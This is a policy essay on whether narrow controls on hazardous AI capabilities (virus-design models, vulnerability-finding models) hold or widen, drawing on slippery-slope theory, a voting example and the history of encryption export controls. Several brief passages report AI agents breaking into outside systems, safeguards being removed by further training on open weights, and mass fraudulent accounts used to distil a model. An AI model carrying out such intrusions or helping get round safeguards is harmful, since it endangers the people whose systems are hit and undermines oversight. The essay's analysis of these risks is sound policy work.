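# Targeted AI Capability Controls: Stable Compromise or Way Station?

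## What targeted controls are and what it means for one to last

Targeted AI capability controls are restrictions on a few hazardous abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), such as designing a dangerous virus or finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. They may apply to the ability itself or to the models, data or users tied to it, but not to the rest of AI. Supporters offer them as a compromise between advocates of openness and advocates of nonproliferation. Advocates of openness want anyone to be able to run, study and modify AI models, and they expect a rule written for virus-design software to spread eventually to everyday chatbots and coding assistants. Advocates of nonproliferation want to reduce risk by limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability. They object that those same chatbots and coding assistants pose most of the danger, so a rule that excludes them protects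 very little and should be broadened.

### Models, weights and uplift

A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks. The large language model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft letters, write code and answer questions about virology. A specialist model works in a single domain, and the specialist models in this dispute are mostly biological. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) defines a biological AI tool as anything that learns from biological data and aims to give predictions, insights or designs related to biology. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure and interactions of biological molecules.

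Developers can train a chatbot to decline a request for help with a weapon, but biological models do not represent intent and cannot refuse a request, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model, through checks on who gets access, what goes into the training data and how people use the result. That makes specialist models an obvious place for a control, but danger may not appear there first. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) expect that the most advanced general-purpose systems will often be the first to develop dangerous capabilities. The two kinds of model also overlap. In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) looked at the twenty biological models trained with the most computing power, and one was a modified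 version of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta.

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model unsupervised, train it further and pass it on. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Carter and Butchello point out that developers cannot undo this, since some version of the model will probably remain available, and that users can remove any safeguards the developer built in. The developers of Evo, a model of genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data as a precaution. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues report that within weeks of the release, other scientists had trained the published weights further on viruses that infect humans. They used a harmless family of viruses, but the method does not depend on their being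 harmless. Instead of publishing the weights, a developer can offer an application programming interface (API), through which users send queries to a model on the developer's own computers. The developer can then watch for misuse and cut a user off.

Uplift is the help a model gives a would-be attacker beyond what is available by other means. A model can contain a great deal of knowledge about pathogens and still provide no uplift if a library provides the same knowledge. Early studies cited by Ritchie and colleagues suggested that models at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could mildly help a layperson towards a biological attack but did not help an expert. Those models are long out of date, but uplift still depends on who the attacker is. It also depends on the date, because once equally good help is free elsewhere, any one model provides no uplift, even though the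 danger is unchanged.

### Resilience, nonproliferation and the ground between them

Openness advocates have an answer to misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, call it resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". For AI, they say, this means making harm less severe when it occurs and making shocks less likely to cause harm at all. A shock might be the theft of a model's weights, or an open-weight release that suddenly puts an offensive ability into many hands. Against biological attack, resilience would include checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks, and stockpiles of protective equipment. These measures work no matter who has the model, and even if the attacker never used one.

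Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and hope for agreement on three of them: protecting institutions such as the free press, building up research and government expertise, and developing direct defences such as early-warning systems and AI tools for defenders. The fourth group includes open model releases. They advise governments to proceed cautiously with this group and stay ready to change course, because wide release might make a superintelligent system harder to control if one arrives.

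Their examples of nonproliferation are export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. They object that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that falling costs would force governments into ever harsher enforcement, and that a society which relies on a few guarded models has nothing to fall back on when the weights leak. They also class as nonproliferation the techniques that make a model "forget" a dual-use ability (one with both harmful and beneficial uses). By that classification, a targeted control is nonproliferation on a small scale. They hold that such measures reduce resilience in the long run, "with limited exceptions". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay mainly about how restrictions escalate, they concede that limiting access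 might help in the short run.

People who hold the middle position try to specify those exceptions. They would rely on resilience for nearly all misuse of AI and restrict only the few abilities that could cause a pandemic or open critical computer systems to attack before defenders had time to respond. They argue that these restrictions are needed because resilience has gaps. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, for instance, support compulsory screening of DNA orders, but observe that no country required it when they wrote in August 2024, and that laboratories around the world can make short strands of DNA by methods more than four decades old and stitch them into whole viral genomes. Screening by DNA suppliers would therefore miss some people. Ritchie and colleagues favor a similar mix for the opposite reason. They doubt that restrictions on biological models would be enough, since developers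 already release many of these models openly, so they want governments to prepare society for wide access as well.

### Who proposes targeted controls, and what they ask for

The biological proposals come mainly from biosecurity researchers at universities and policy institutes, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The proposals differ a good deal in what they would restrict. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues want a government agency to evaluate a "narrow class" of advanced biological models before release and to impose safeguards if needed, with "a presumption toward openness". They warn that trying to control a vast swath of AI research would probably do more harm than good.

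In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling newly created data instead. They divide biological data into five levels and place no restrictions on the lowest, which covers the vast majority of data. They argue that such a rule could help open-source developers, because there is less reason to worry about people downloading a model if they cannot get the data needed to teach it about human viruses. The small restriction on data is meant to allow more freedom everywhere else.

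Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, propose managed access, which means giving a capability only to vetted users and vetting them more strictly when the capability is more dangerous. They sort biological tools into four risk levels and set separate conditions for sharing the full model and for offering it through an API.

| Risk level | Carter and Butchello's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
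|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
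| 4, high | Learns from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what their variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

Level 2 checks require little more than a working email address and an affiliation with a plausible institution. At level 4, the provider would look at grant documents or call a colleague. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at the upper levels than at the lower ones, and argue that an API can widen access in practice because many biologists lack the computers and expertise to run a downloaded model. Still, only level 1 is fully open. A broad biological model that nobody has shown to be dangerous sits at level 2, where its developer would no longer publish the weights openly. An openness advocate could fairly question how targeted that is.

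Companies already operate the leading cyber example, which they built without waiting for a law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology companies, security vendors and the maintainers of critical software so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme provides specially tuned models to a wider group of vetted organisations and researchers. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (2026), describe both programmes as differential access, which means shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain more than attackers. They ask the US government to extend the approach to federal agencies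 and operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities, and to help them use the models. The researchers who coined the term wrote in Lawfare that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into defence for the organisations that most need it.

The programmes buy time, but perhaps not much. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released a model that came close to Mythos on cybersecurity benchmarks. They also cite estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months. The cyber case also differs from the biological one in what the control restricts. Anthropic was worried about one ability, but it held back the whole model because that ability was part of a general-purpose system.

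A developer can also try to limit which questions a model answers, and for whom. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of test questions that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built on this principle. Models should refuse some of the questions for everyone, answer others only for verified researchers, and always answer the rest, including harmless questions that sound alarming.

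### Four things that can happen to a boundary

A stable compromise is a boundary that both sides can accept and that lasts as technology and politics change. A way station is a temporary boundary that leads to wider control or to none. People can accept a boundary without approving of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer a usable standard: governments should prefer policies that people with a wide range of values can accept, and should avoid restrictions on freedom that people can reasonably reject.

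Once a boundary exists, it can hold, it can widen, or governments can drop it. It can widen by drift, also called scope creep, when officials or companies stretch a rule to things it did not originally cover without anyone deciding whether the wider rule is worth having. It can also widen by open decision, as when a legislature considers new evidence and votes to extend the rule.

Drift is harder to distinguish from decision in practice than in theory. Ten small extensions, each with a public notice and a decent reason, may add up to a regime that no one ever judged as a whole, which is also drift. A control can even widen without any change to its text. If it applies to any model that can complete a certain hacking task, it will cover ordinary coding assistants once they can complete that task.

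Some proposals include a way to widen the controls later. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues say governments may one day need to evaluate models that can run laboratory experiments on their own, even if those models were never trained on biological data. They would therefore give regulators "sufficient, although not unlimited, flexibility" to redefine which models count. Some readers will see this as a sensible provision for review, others as the first step toward ever broader controls. Much depends on who makes the later decision and on what grounds.

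Strictly, a targeted control is a stable compromise only if its boundary holds, but the other outcomes don't all count against targeted controls in the same way. Openness advocates predict that the boundary will drift. A legislature's open decision to widen it may instead mean that nonproliferation advocates were right about the threat and persuaded lawmakers. A government might also drop a control because the danger proved small, because defences caught up, or because everyone had the capability anyway, and the control failed only in the last case.

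### Principled lines and visible lines

A boundary is principled if the reason for controlling what lies inside it does not apply equally to what lies outside. The economist Thomas Schelling gave reasons to doubt that such boundaries last longest. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described how people who must coordinate, or bargain without trusting each other, settle on an outcome that stands out, now called a focal point, even if nothing else recommends it. A retreating army makes its stand at a river because that is the only place it can retreat to without leading the enemy to expect it to retreat further. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of the book, explains that each party is guided by what it expects the other to accept, knowing that the other reasons the same way, so they often settle on something as crude as equal shares or the terms of an earlier, logically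 irrelevant deal.

Schelling's best example was the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that by about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives, so the amount of destruction no longer explained the line. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, had called it a "false distinction" in 1953 and wanted to break it down. But the line held, and by the time of the lecture, sixty years had passed without nuclear weapons being used in war. Schelling thought it lasted because everyone could see it and because there was no natural place to stop beyond it. Each year of restraint also strengthened it. When planners proposed the neutron bomb, a small weapon that would kill people with comparatively little damage to buildings, opponents argued that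 armies would be tempted to use it because it was milder, and that this would blur the line.

Schelling thought such lines could be destroyed. He warned that an official who wants a barrier gone may try to weaken it on occasions when it hardly matters, so that it will be weaker when it does. He also allowed that luck may have helped the nuclear line last. The comparison with AI has further limits. A handful of governments kept the nuclear line, each could see at once if another crossed it, and one side's restraint gave the other a reason for its own. By contrast, a great many developers can release an AI model, some of them anonymously, and a single release is enough to defeat a control meant to keep a capability unavailable.

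An AI rule could easily be the opposite, principled but weak. A rule that covered every model giving serious uplift to a maker of biological weapons, and no others, would match the harm exactly. But nobody can directly observe where uplift begins. Experts would have to infer it from tests, the tests would change from year to year, and anyone who disliked a ruling could dispute the method. As a result, neither camp could be sure that the other was keeping to the bargain.

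### Four tests for a boundary

Four questions, which none of the works above poses as a set, bring these considerations to bear on any proposed line.

1. Does the reason for control stop at the line?
2. Does the line cover enough of the threat to be worth its cost?
3. Can a developer tell beforehand which side of the line a model is on?
4. Does the line keep its meaning as abilities grow and costs fall?

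The first question reflects the openness camp's fear. If the argument for restricting a virus-design tool applies just as well to a chatbot that can do the same work, anyone who accepted it for the tool will find it hard to reject for the chatbot. The second question is mainly the nonproliferation camp's concern, but it also matters to openness advocates because "cost" includes shutting out researchers by mistake. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that legitimacy checks tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer ones, particularly those in poorer countries.

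On the third question, the history of research oversight is discouraging. Under US policy on hazardous experiments, scientists have had to judge whether they can "reasonably anticipate" that their work will produce a more infectious pathogen. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues criticise that standard as too vague to apply consistently, and they want objective rules, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral arbiter. Yet their draft definitions of the restricted data levels depend on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They know that the draft needs work, and they want an expert board to replace the general wording with named viral families, types of data and quantities. Even careful critics of the phrase still use it, which suggests how hard it is to define the limits of a capability clearly.

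On the fourth question, they also acknowledge that their scheme assumes a model needs laboratory measurements of what viral variants do, and cannot learn the most dangerous skills from genetic sequences alone. They write that the framework would require revision if models came to generalise well enough from sequences. The pressure is already visible in computer security. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities double every four months, which would mean an eightfold rise in a year. A threshold that covers only the most capable model one spring could cover middling ones by the next.

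A proposal may do well on one question because it does badly on another. A rule written in terms of uplift is defined by the harm it is meant to prevent, so the reason for the rule doesn't extend beyond what it covers, but a developer can't know whether the rule covers a model until that model has been built and tested. Before training begins, any developer can calculate whether a model will cross a threshold of computing power, but nothing about viruses or software changes at that threshold.

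## The argument that narrow controls will widen

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue in detail that restrictions on AI will spread. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI creates risks even its developers cannot foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous. Their essay is not about narrow targets such as virus-design software, but it explains what a government may do when a restriction starts to leak, as narrow restrictions also can.

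### From a leaking restriction to a licence

As a series of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and the core techniques for building it are well known.
2. Restricting a capability therefore delays its spread by a few months at most.
3. A government that wants to keep the capability scarce for longer must restrict open-weight models, and even API access to capable models.
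4. To do that, it needs a licensing regime with continuing authority over which models developers may release.
5. If people who propose restrictions cannot say where they would stop, it is reasonable to expect their demands to grow as capabilities advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that nuclear nonproliferation required inspections, diplomacy and even military confrontation, but did not need rebuilding every few years. Other digital technologies with both harmful and beneficial uses will follow AI, and each could prompt the same demands. They therefore fear a permanent expansion of government power over what people may build, publish and research.

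They ask advocates of extraordinary measures to state their limits, including whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for each new release, or restrict the movement between countries of researchers who build frontier AI. Supporters of targeted controls can answer at least some of these questions, as Carter and Butchello do with their four risk levels, but they can't say what the officials who later hold these powers would do.

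In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that compromise between their view of AI and the fear of superintelligence was "unlikely to work". Restrictions that might contain a superintelligence, they argued, would concentrate the market and worsen more ordinary risks.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object equally to every restriction. They place government interventions on a spectrum and give three marks of an extraordinary one:

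- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harms that people anticipate and not harms that have occurred. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative would work.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product someone else might misuse.
- It bypasses normal processes of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order, and so avoids democratic accountability.

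An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They rank voluntary pre-release evaluation of models, the subject of a rumoured executive order at the time, relatively low on this scale and think it could give defenders time to prepare. They also call export controls on AI chips modest, because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods, but doubt that these controls do much to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

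A law that required safety reviews of the most hazardous biological models would be precautionary and would burden developers instead of attackers, but it would not bypass the legislature. If an official imposed the same reviews by letter, it would have all three marks. That can happen: on 12 June 2026 a secret letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

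Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that such improvisation has become a habit. They write that the US government relies on laws Congress wrote for other purposes and industries, and that each shortcut adds to a "regulatory debt", much as hasty patches make software harder to change. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Narayanan and Kapoor also blame weak legislation and administration for the appeal of unilateral action, but they would put the effort into resilience. Either way, how a government adopts a narrow control matters as much as what the control covers.

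### How one step can lead to another

A government that needs more power to enforce a rule still has to win support for that power. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) examines how an earlier decision can help. Volokh, a law professor, takes many of his examples from gun control, surveillance and free speech. He defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might favour makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. This can happen even when there is a sound distinction between the two decisions, because the people who make the later one may draw the line somewhere else.

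One way a narrow control can widen is by making broader controls easier to carry out. If gun owners have to register, the government knows which houses to search, so confiscation becomes easier even if nobody has changed their mind about guns. Volokh recommends asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers a proposed measure would give the government, and what else these would make easier. A control on hazardous biological models might give the government a staff of evaluators, a register of developers and a procedure for delaying releases, all of which would also be useful for controlling chatbots.

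A law can also change attitudes. Someone who knows little about the drug peyote may reasonably infer from its ban that it is dangerous, since Congress presumably consulted experts. Volokh expects people to defer in this way most often on complex subjects where they have no strong views. People may also remember a simpler reason for a law than the one lawmakers gave. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let police record the numbers a person dialled without a warrant, partly because callers knew that phone companies kept such records. When Congress debated internet tracking in 2001, both sides cited the ruling but no longer mentioned this part of the reasoning, which did not fit the internet. A legislature might similarly restrict virus-design models because they cannot refuse requests and few people need them, and the public might later remember only that the government restricts dangerous AI.

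Demands for equal treatment can have a similar effect. Some voters may oppose all state funding for private schools but insist that religious schools receive it if secular ones do. A university laboratory that has to vet every user of its protein model could complain that a company's chatbot answers the same questions for anyone. Lawmakers could remove the unfairness by lifting the laboratory's vetting requirement or by restricting the chatbot.

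Some extensions succeed because hardly anyone notices them. Few voters will study a ban on one rare type of rifle, and reporters are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series than the first. Volokh thinks this favours changes backed by elite institutions or a committed minority. Yearly adjustments to a technical threshold for AI models would attract little attention.

A measure can also weaken the opposition to the next one. In one of Volokh's hypothetical cases, costly safety classes reduce gun owners from 50% to 40% of the population. Support for a handgun ban then rises from 47.5% to 53%, although support among owners and among non-owners stays the same. Limits on publishing weights could likewise reduce the number of people who work with open models and would defend them, and could strengthen companies that benefit from the limits. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout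 (2026) warns that a ban on open-weight models would protect a small group of American firms from competition and encourage them to lobby for their own advantage.

The mechanism closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is what Volokh calls enforcement need. Some people think banning marijuana is slightly unwise, but leaving a ban unenforced is much worse. They vote against any ban, but once a weak one exists, they vote to enforce it strictly. If a government restricts a hacking model and an equally capable one appears on a download site a few months later, voters like these may support a crackdown on open weights even if they never wanted the original restriction.

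### How a compromise can backfire

A hypothetical example shows how shared costs can make a compromise backfire on the people who accept it. Suppose 40% of voters want general control of AI whatever it costs, and 40% want no control. The remaining 20% are swing voters, who weigh value against cost. They value general control at 7 and narrow control at 2. General control costs 10, of which 6 pays for an evaluation office. Narrow control costs 6 because it needs only that office. A proposal needs a majority to pass.

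| Proposal | Value to swing voters | Cost | Who votes for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General control, starting from nothing | 7 | 10 | The 40% who want general control | Fails with 40% |
| Narrow control, starting from nothing | 2 | 6 | The same 40%, plus 15 points from the openness camp | Passes with 55% |
| General control, once narrow control exists | 5 extra | 4 extra | The same 40%, plus the 20% who are swing voters | Passes with 60% |

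Narrow control passes only because 15 points of the openness camp accept it as a compromise. The swing voters oppose it because it costs more than they think it is worth. Once voters have paid for the office, general control costs only another 4 and is worth another 5 to the swing voters, so they support it. The people who compromised end up with the outcome they most opposed, and they cannot easily reverse it, because repeal would not recover the money and the swing voters would lose something they value. If six of the 15 points had refused to compromise, neither control would have passed.

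The swing voters also lose, because they have paid 10 for something they value at 7, even though each of their votes made sense at the time.

The example is adapted from Volokh's hypothetical about cameras on street lamps. In his version, 42% of voters would support cameras with face recognition and permanent archives at the outset. Plain cameras would get 56%, and once they were installed, 60% would vote to add face recognition and archives.

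The control can stay narrow if the costs are different. If the office cost 4 and the rest of general control cost 6, the swing voters would have to pay 6 for an extra 5 in value, and they would vote no. A narrow control is therefore safer for openness advocates if it creates little that a general control could use. On this reasoning, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues' controls on pathogen data, for example, are safer than a new agency to test models. Volokh makes a similar point when he suggests that a city could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with face recognition.

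The example also assumes that the money cannot be recovered. That is realistic for cameras, but an evaluation office mainly has running costs, such as salaries. If abolishing general control saved the full 10, the swing voters would gain 3, and together with the openness camp they would have 60% of the vote. Widening would then be easier to reverse, provided that abolition was put to a vote.

### How well the premises hold up

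The lack of a physical bottleneck is clearest when someone copies a finished model, but making a new one is harder. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that companies behind the frontier cannot use open models to start a cycle of self-improvement because the research and training need too much computing power. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

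Stout is more sceptical and calls American chip restrictions expensive speed bumps. He cites a study which found that a 2007 US export rule reduced the targeted Chinese imports in the short term but also led the affected firms to spend more on research and file more patents in the controlled technologies. Even if chip controls work better than he expects, they are hardly targeted, since the same chips can train a virus-design model or a translation tool.

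The estimate of a few months looks sound for models that the public can use. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, and Stout reports that even sceptical observers rated it about equal to the best public models from early that year. danielms thinks the gap between open models and the leading companies' internal ones is probably widening. A wider gap would matter for the risk of self-improving AI, but outsiders can't misuse models that companies keep internal.

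A delay of a few months may still be worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support giving defenders time, and they predict ever more demanding measures from governments that try to keep a capability scarce. A government that wants only to delay a hacking capability while companies repair their software has no need to restrict open weights afterwards. But if the delay ends before the repairs are finished, the government may want more time.

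Stout argues that governments that do want more time don't need to restrict open models. He would instead have companies police their own APIs, where they can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation, training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic has also disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Better policing would slow companies that copy models, but not those that develop the same abilities independently. It would also confirm part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because companies would be checking the customers of general-purpose models, though on their own initiative.

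The step from there to licensing is less certain. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic shows that officials don't need a licensing law to stop a company from offering a model. Published weights are harder to restrict. Stout notes that freely published software generally falls outside US export regulations, and that the statute on emergency economic powers exempts informational materials. A government might therefore need new legislation to restrict open weights, which would at least force it to make the decision publicly.

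The weakest premise is the one about advocates who don't state a limit. They may not have worked out the details, and some advocates do state limits. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (Gyges, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that a government power to block models "must be scoped" to four specific risks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends intervening only in AI development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. danielms wants to stop frontier development altogether, but says this does not require a ban on open-weight models.

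Stated limits may not reassure openness advocates, however. Amodei would limit the reasons for blocking a model but not the kinds of model that can be blocked, so chatbots could still be blocked. The Commerce Department's letter arrived a few days after his essay, and Gyges argues that Anthropic had directly asked for such an order. When Anthropic later said that it opposed a ban on open-weight models, Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt that the company wanted to ban everything that made them good. Volokh thinks this kind of suspicion can be rational, because voters who lack the time to assess every proposal may reasonably start out opposed to modest ones from groups that want to go further. Even a sincere advocate of narrow controls cannot bind later legislators and officials.

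### Objections and replies

Lister (2006), in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, recounts sceptics' complaint that people make slippery-slope arguments instead of debating the proposal in front of them. A virus-design model's resemblance to a chatbot in some respects does not by itself show that controls on one will lead to controls on the other. Volokh agrees that such arguments need a plausible account of the steps between. Narayanan and Kapoor offer one, in which leaks create a demand for stronger enforcement. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, explain that resemblance can matter too, because actions in law and policy usually need a justification. People may therefore slide from one justification to the next, as they might from justifying controls on virus-design models to justifying controls on chatbots.

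But a plausible mechanism does not establish how often controls widen. Volokh wants historical case studies, including cases where widening seemed likely and never happened. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, encryption, the US government eventually rolled back its restrictions. The same mechanisms could also affect resilience measures. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their contrast as one between a single big intervention and many little ones, but little interventions can grow too. Narayanan and Kapoor support screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would give governments new information and new staff.

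Refusing narrow controls can also backfire. Volokh acknowledges that blocking a modest measure may make a drastic one more likely if the public is angry that nobody has acted. After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, including an Australian health data portal, bipartisan US legislation raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Some people expect a first disaster to bring a ban on open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

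They reply that resilience is the better way to avoid this. A narrow control would help only if it prevents the disaster. In the voting example, the swing voters value general control at 7. If the office exists, that is already enough for them to support general control, but without the office, a disaster would have to raise the value above 10. A narrow control that fails to prevent a disaster therefore leaves the openness camp worse off than if it had refused the control, because the government already has much of what it needs for general control.

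Sometimes a control should widen because the danger has grown. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call for safety rules on research and testing after badly designed company experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models in those experiments had not been released, so rules that apply only at release would have come too late. Anton Leicht's essay *Locked Down* describes the threat extending from cyberattacks to new pathogens, and today's most advanced capabilities eventually reaching open models on consumer hardware.

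By Volokh's definition, widening for these reasons is a slippery slope only if the earlier control made it more likely. In the voting example, if new evidence raised the value swing voters place on general control to 11, general control would pass with 60% even if no office existed, so the earlier compromise would not have caused it. If they still valued it at 7, it would pass only because the office already existed.

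Openness advocates can reply that it matters who assesses the new evidence. Volokh warns that people who backed a measure tend to judge its results too favourably, which can build support for a broader one. He suggests that opponents of the broader measure insist on sound evaluation while the first is still under debate, because that is when they have the most bargaining power. For AI, openness advocates would need to settle who measures the danger before there is an office whose budget may depend on that measurement.

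## How earlier narrow controls changed over time

Volokh's mechanisms explain how a narrow control could widen, but not whether such controls usually do. Four American controls on dual-use technology offer some evidence, covering encryption software, hacking tools, experiments on dangerous pathogens and advanced computer chips. In each case officials set out to restrict a limited hazard and later changed the scope of the restrictions, often more than once. The controls on encryption and hacking tools narrowed, while oversight of pathogen experiments widened. Chip controls widened for just over two years, and then a new administration abandoned the widest version.

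### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 56-bit key therefore takes about 65,000 times as many guesses as a 40-bit one. For much of the twentieth century, almost nobody outside government used strong encryption, and US regulations classed nearly all of it as a munition. The State Department licensed exports with advice from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys. Companies could not challenge the classification in court, and officials did not have to consider whether foreign rivals already sold the same thing.

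The control applied only to exports, but it also affected Americans, who were free to use any encryption at home. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption, explains that many companies could not afford to make two versions of a product, so their American customers got the weak one too. The internet widened the rule's reach, because officials treated posting software online as exporting it. PGP, Phil Zimmermann's free program for encrypting email, was posted only on American sites, but foreigners obtained copies. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

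The government also tried to use the restriction on foreign sales to get access to everyone's messages, including those of Americans. In 1993 the White House had proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of every chip's key. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the design in 1994, and the plan failed. Officials then tried to persuade companies to build in a similar arrangement themselves by offering export licences. From late 1996 a company could export 56-bit products if it agreed to develop, within two years, a way to recover the keys. Openness advocates can cite this as a clear attempt at scope creep.

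The attempt failed, and over the next four years the control shrank:

- In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which regulates dual-use goods.
- In May 1997 Commerce eased the rules for products that protect financial transactions.
- In September 1998 the administration allowed exports of 56-bit products to nearly every country and stopped asking for key recovery in return.
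- In January 2000 new regulations allowed exports of any key length to companies and individuals in all but seven countries, usually after a technical review.
- In October 2000 the department removed most remaining distinctions between government and private customers in 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

The international control on encryption widened while the American one was narrowing. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, ended a general exemption for mass-market encryption software and told members to review products with keys longer than 64 bits. This wider control did not matter for long. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes how the European Union abolished controls on encryption trade among its own members in 2000, after which the United States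 relaxed its rules for the same countries.

Software companies, civil-liberties groups and cryptographers together pushed for the loosening. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, and a 1999 survey that found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, an academic history, concludes that the controls of the early 1990s were increasingly failing to stop the spread of cryptography. In Congress, 258 members of the House, a majority, sponsored a bill to lift most of the restrictions, but two House committees approved much stricter versions, and none of the versions became law. The administration meanwhile announced an FBI-run technical centre to help police deal with encrypted evidence. In the terms of the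 AI debate, it was funding some resilience while giving up some nonproliferation.

The courts' role is easy to exaggerate. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had written, and argued that requiring a licence amounted to censorship before publication. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The Commerce Department could refuse a licence whenever an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the panel called that standard "little better than no constraint at all". The court withdrew the opinion at the end of September so that more judges could rehear the case. But the White House had announced two weeks earlier, while the ruling still stood, that it would relax the controls. In February 2000 the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that the new rules let him post his code.

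Other plaintiffs had mixed results. The engineer Phil Karn could export a book containing encryption code but not a disk containing the same code, and a judge dismissed his challenge in 1996. Another appeals court held in April 2000 that source code is protected speech, but Commerce had already issued its new rules. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor credit both court rulings and executive action with rolling back the controls. The dates suggest that the lawsuits added to the pressure, but no ruling that struck down the controls survived appeal.

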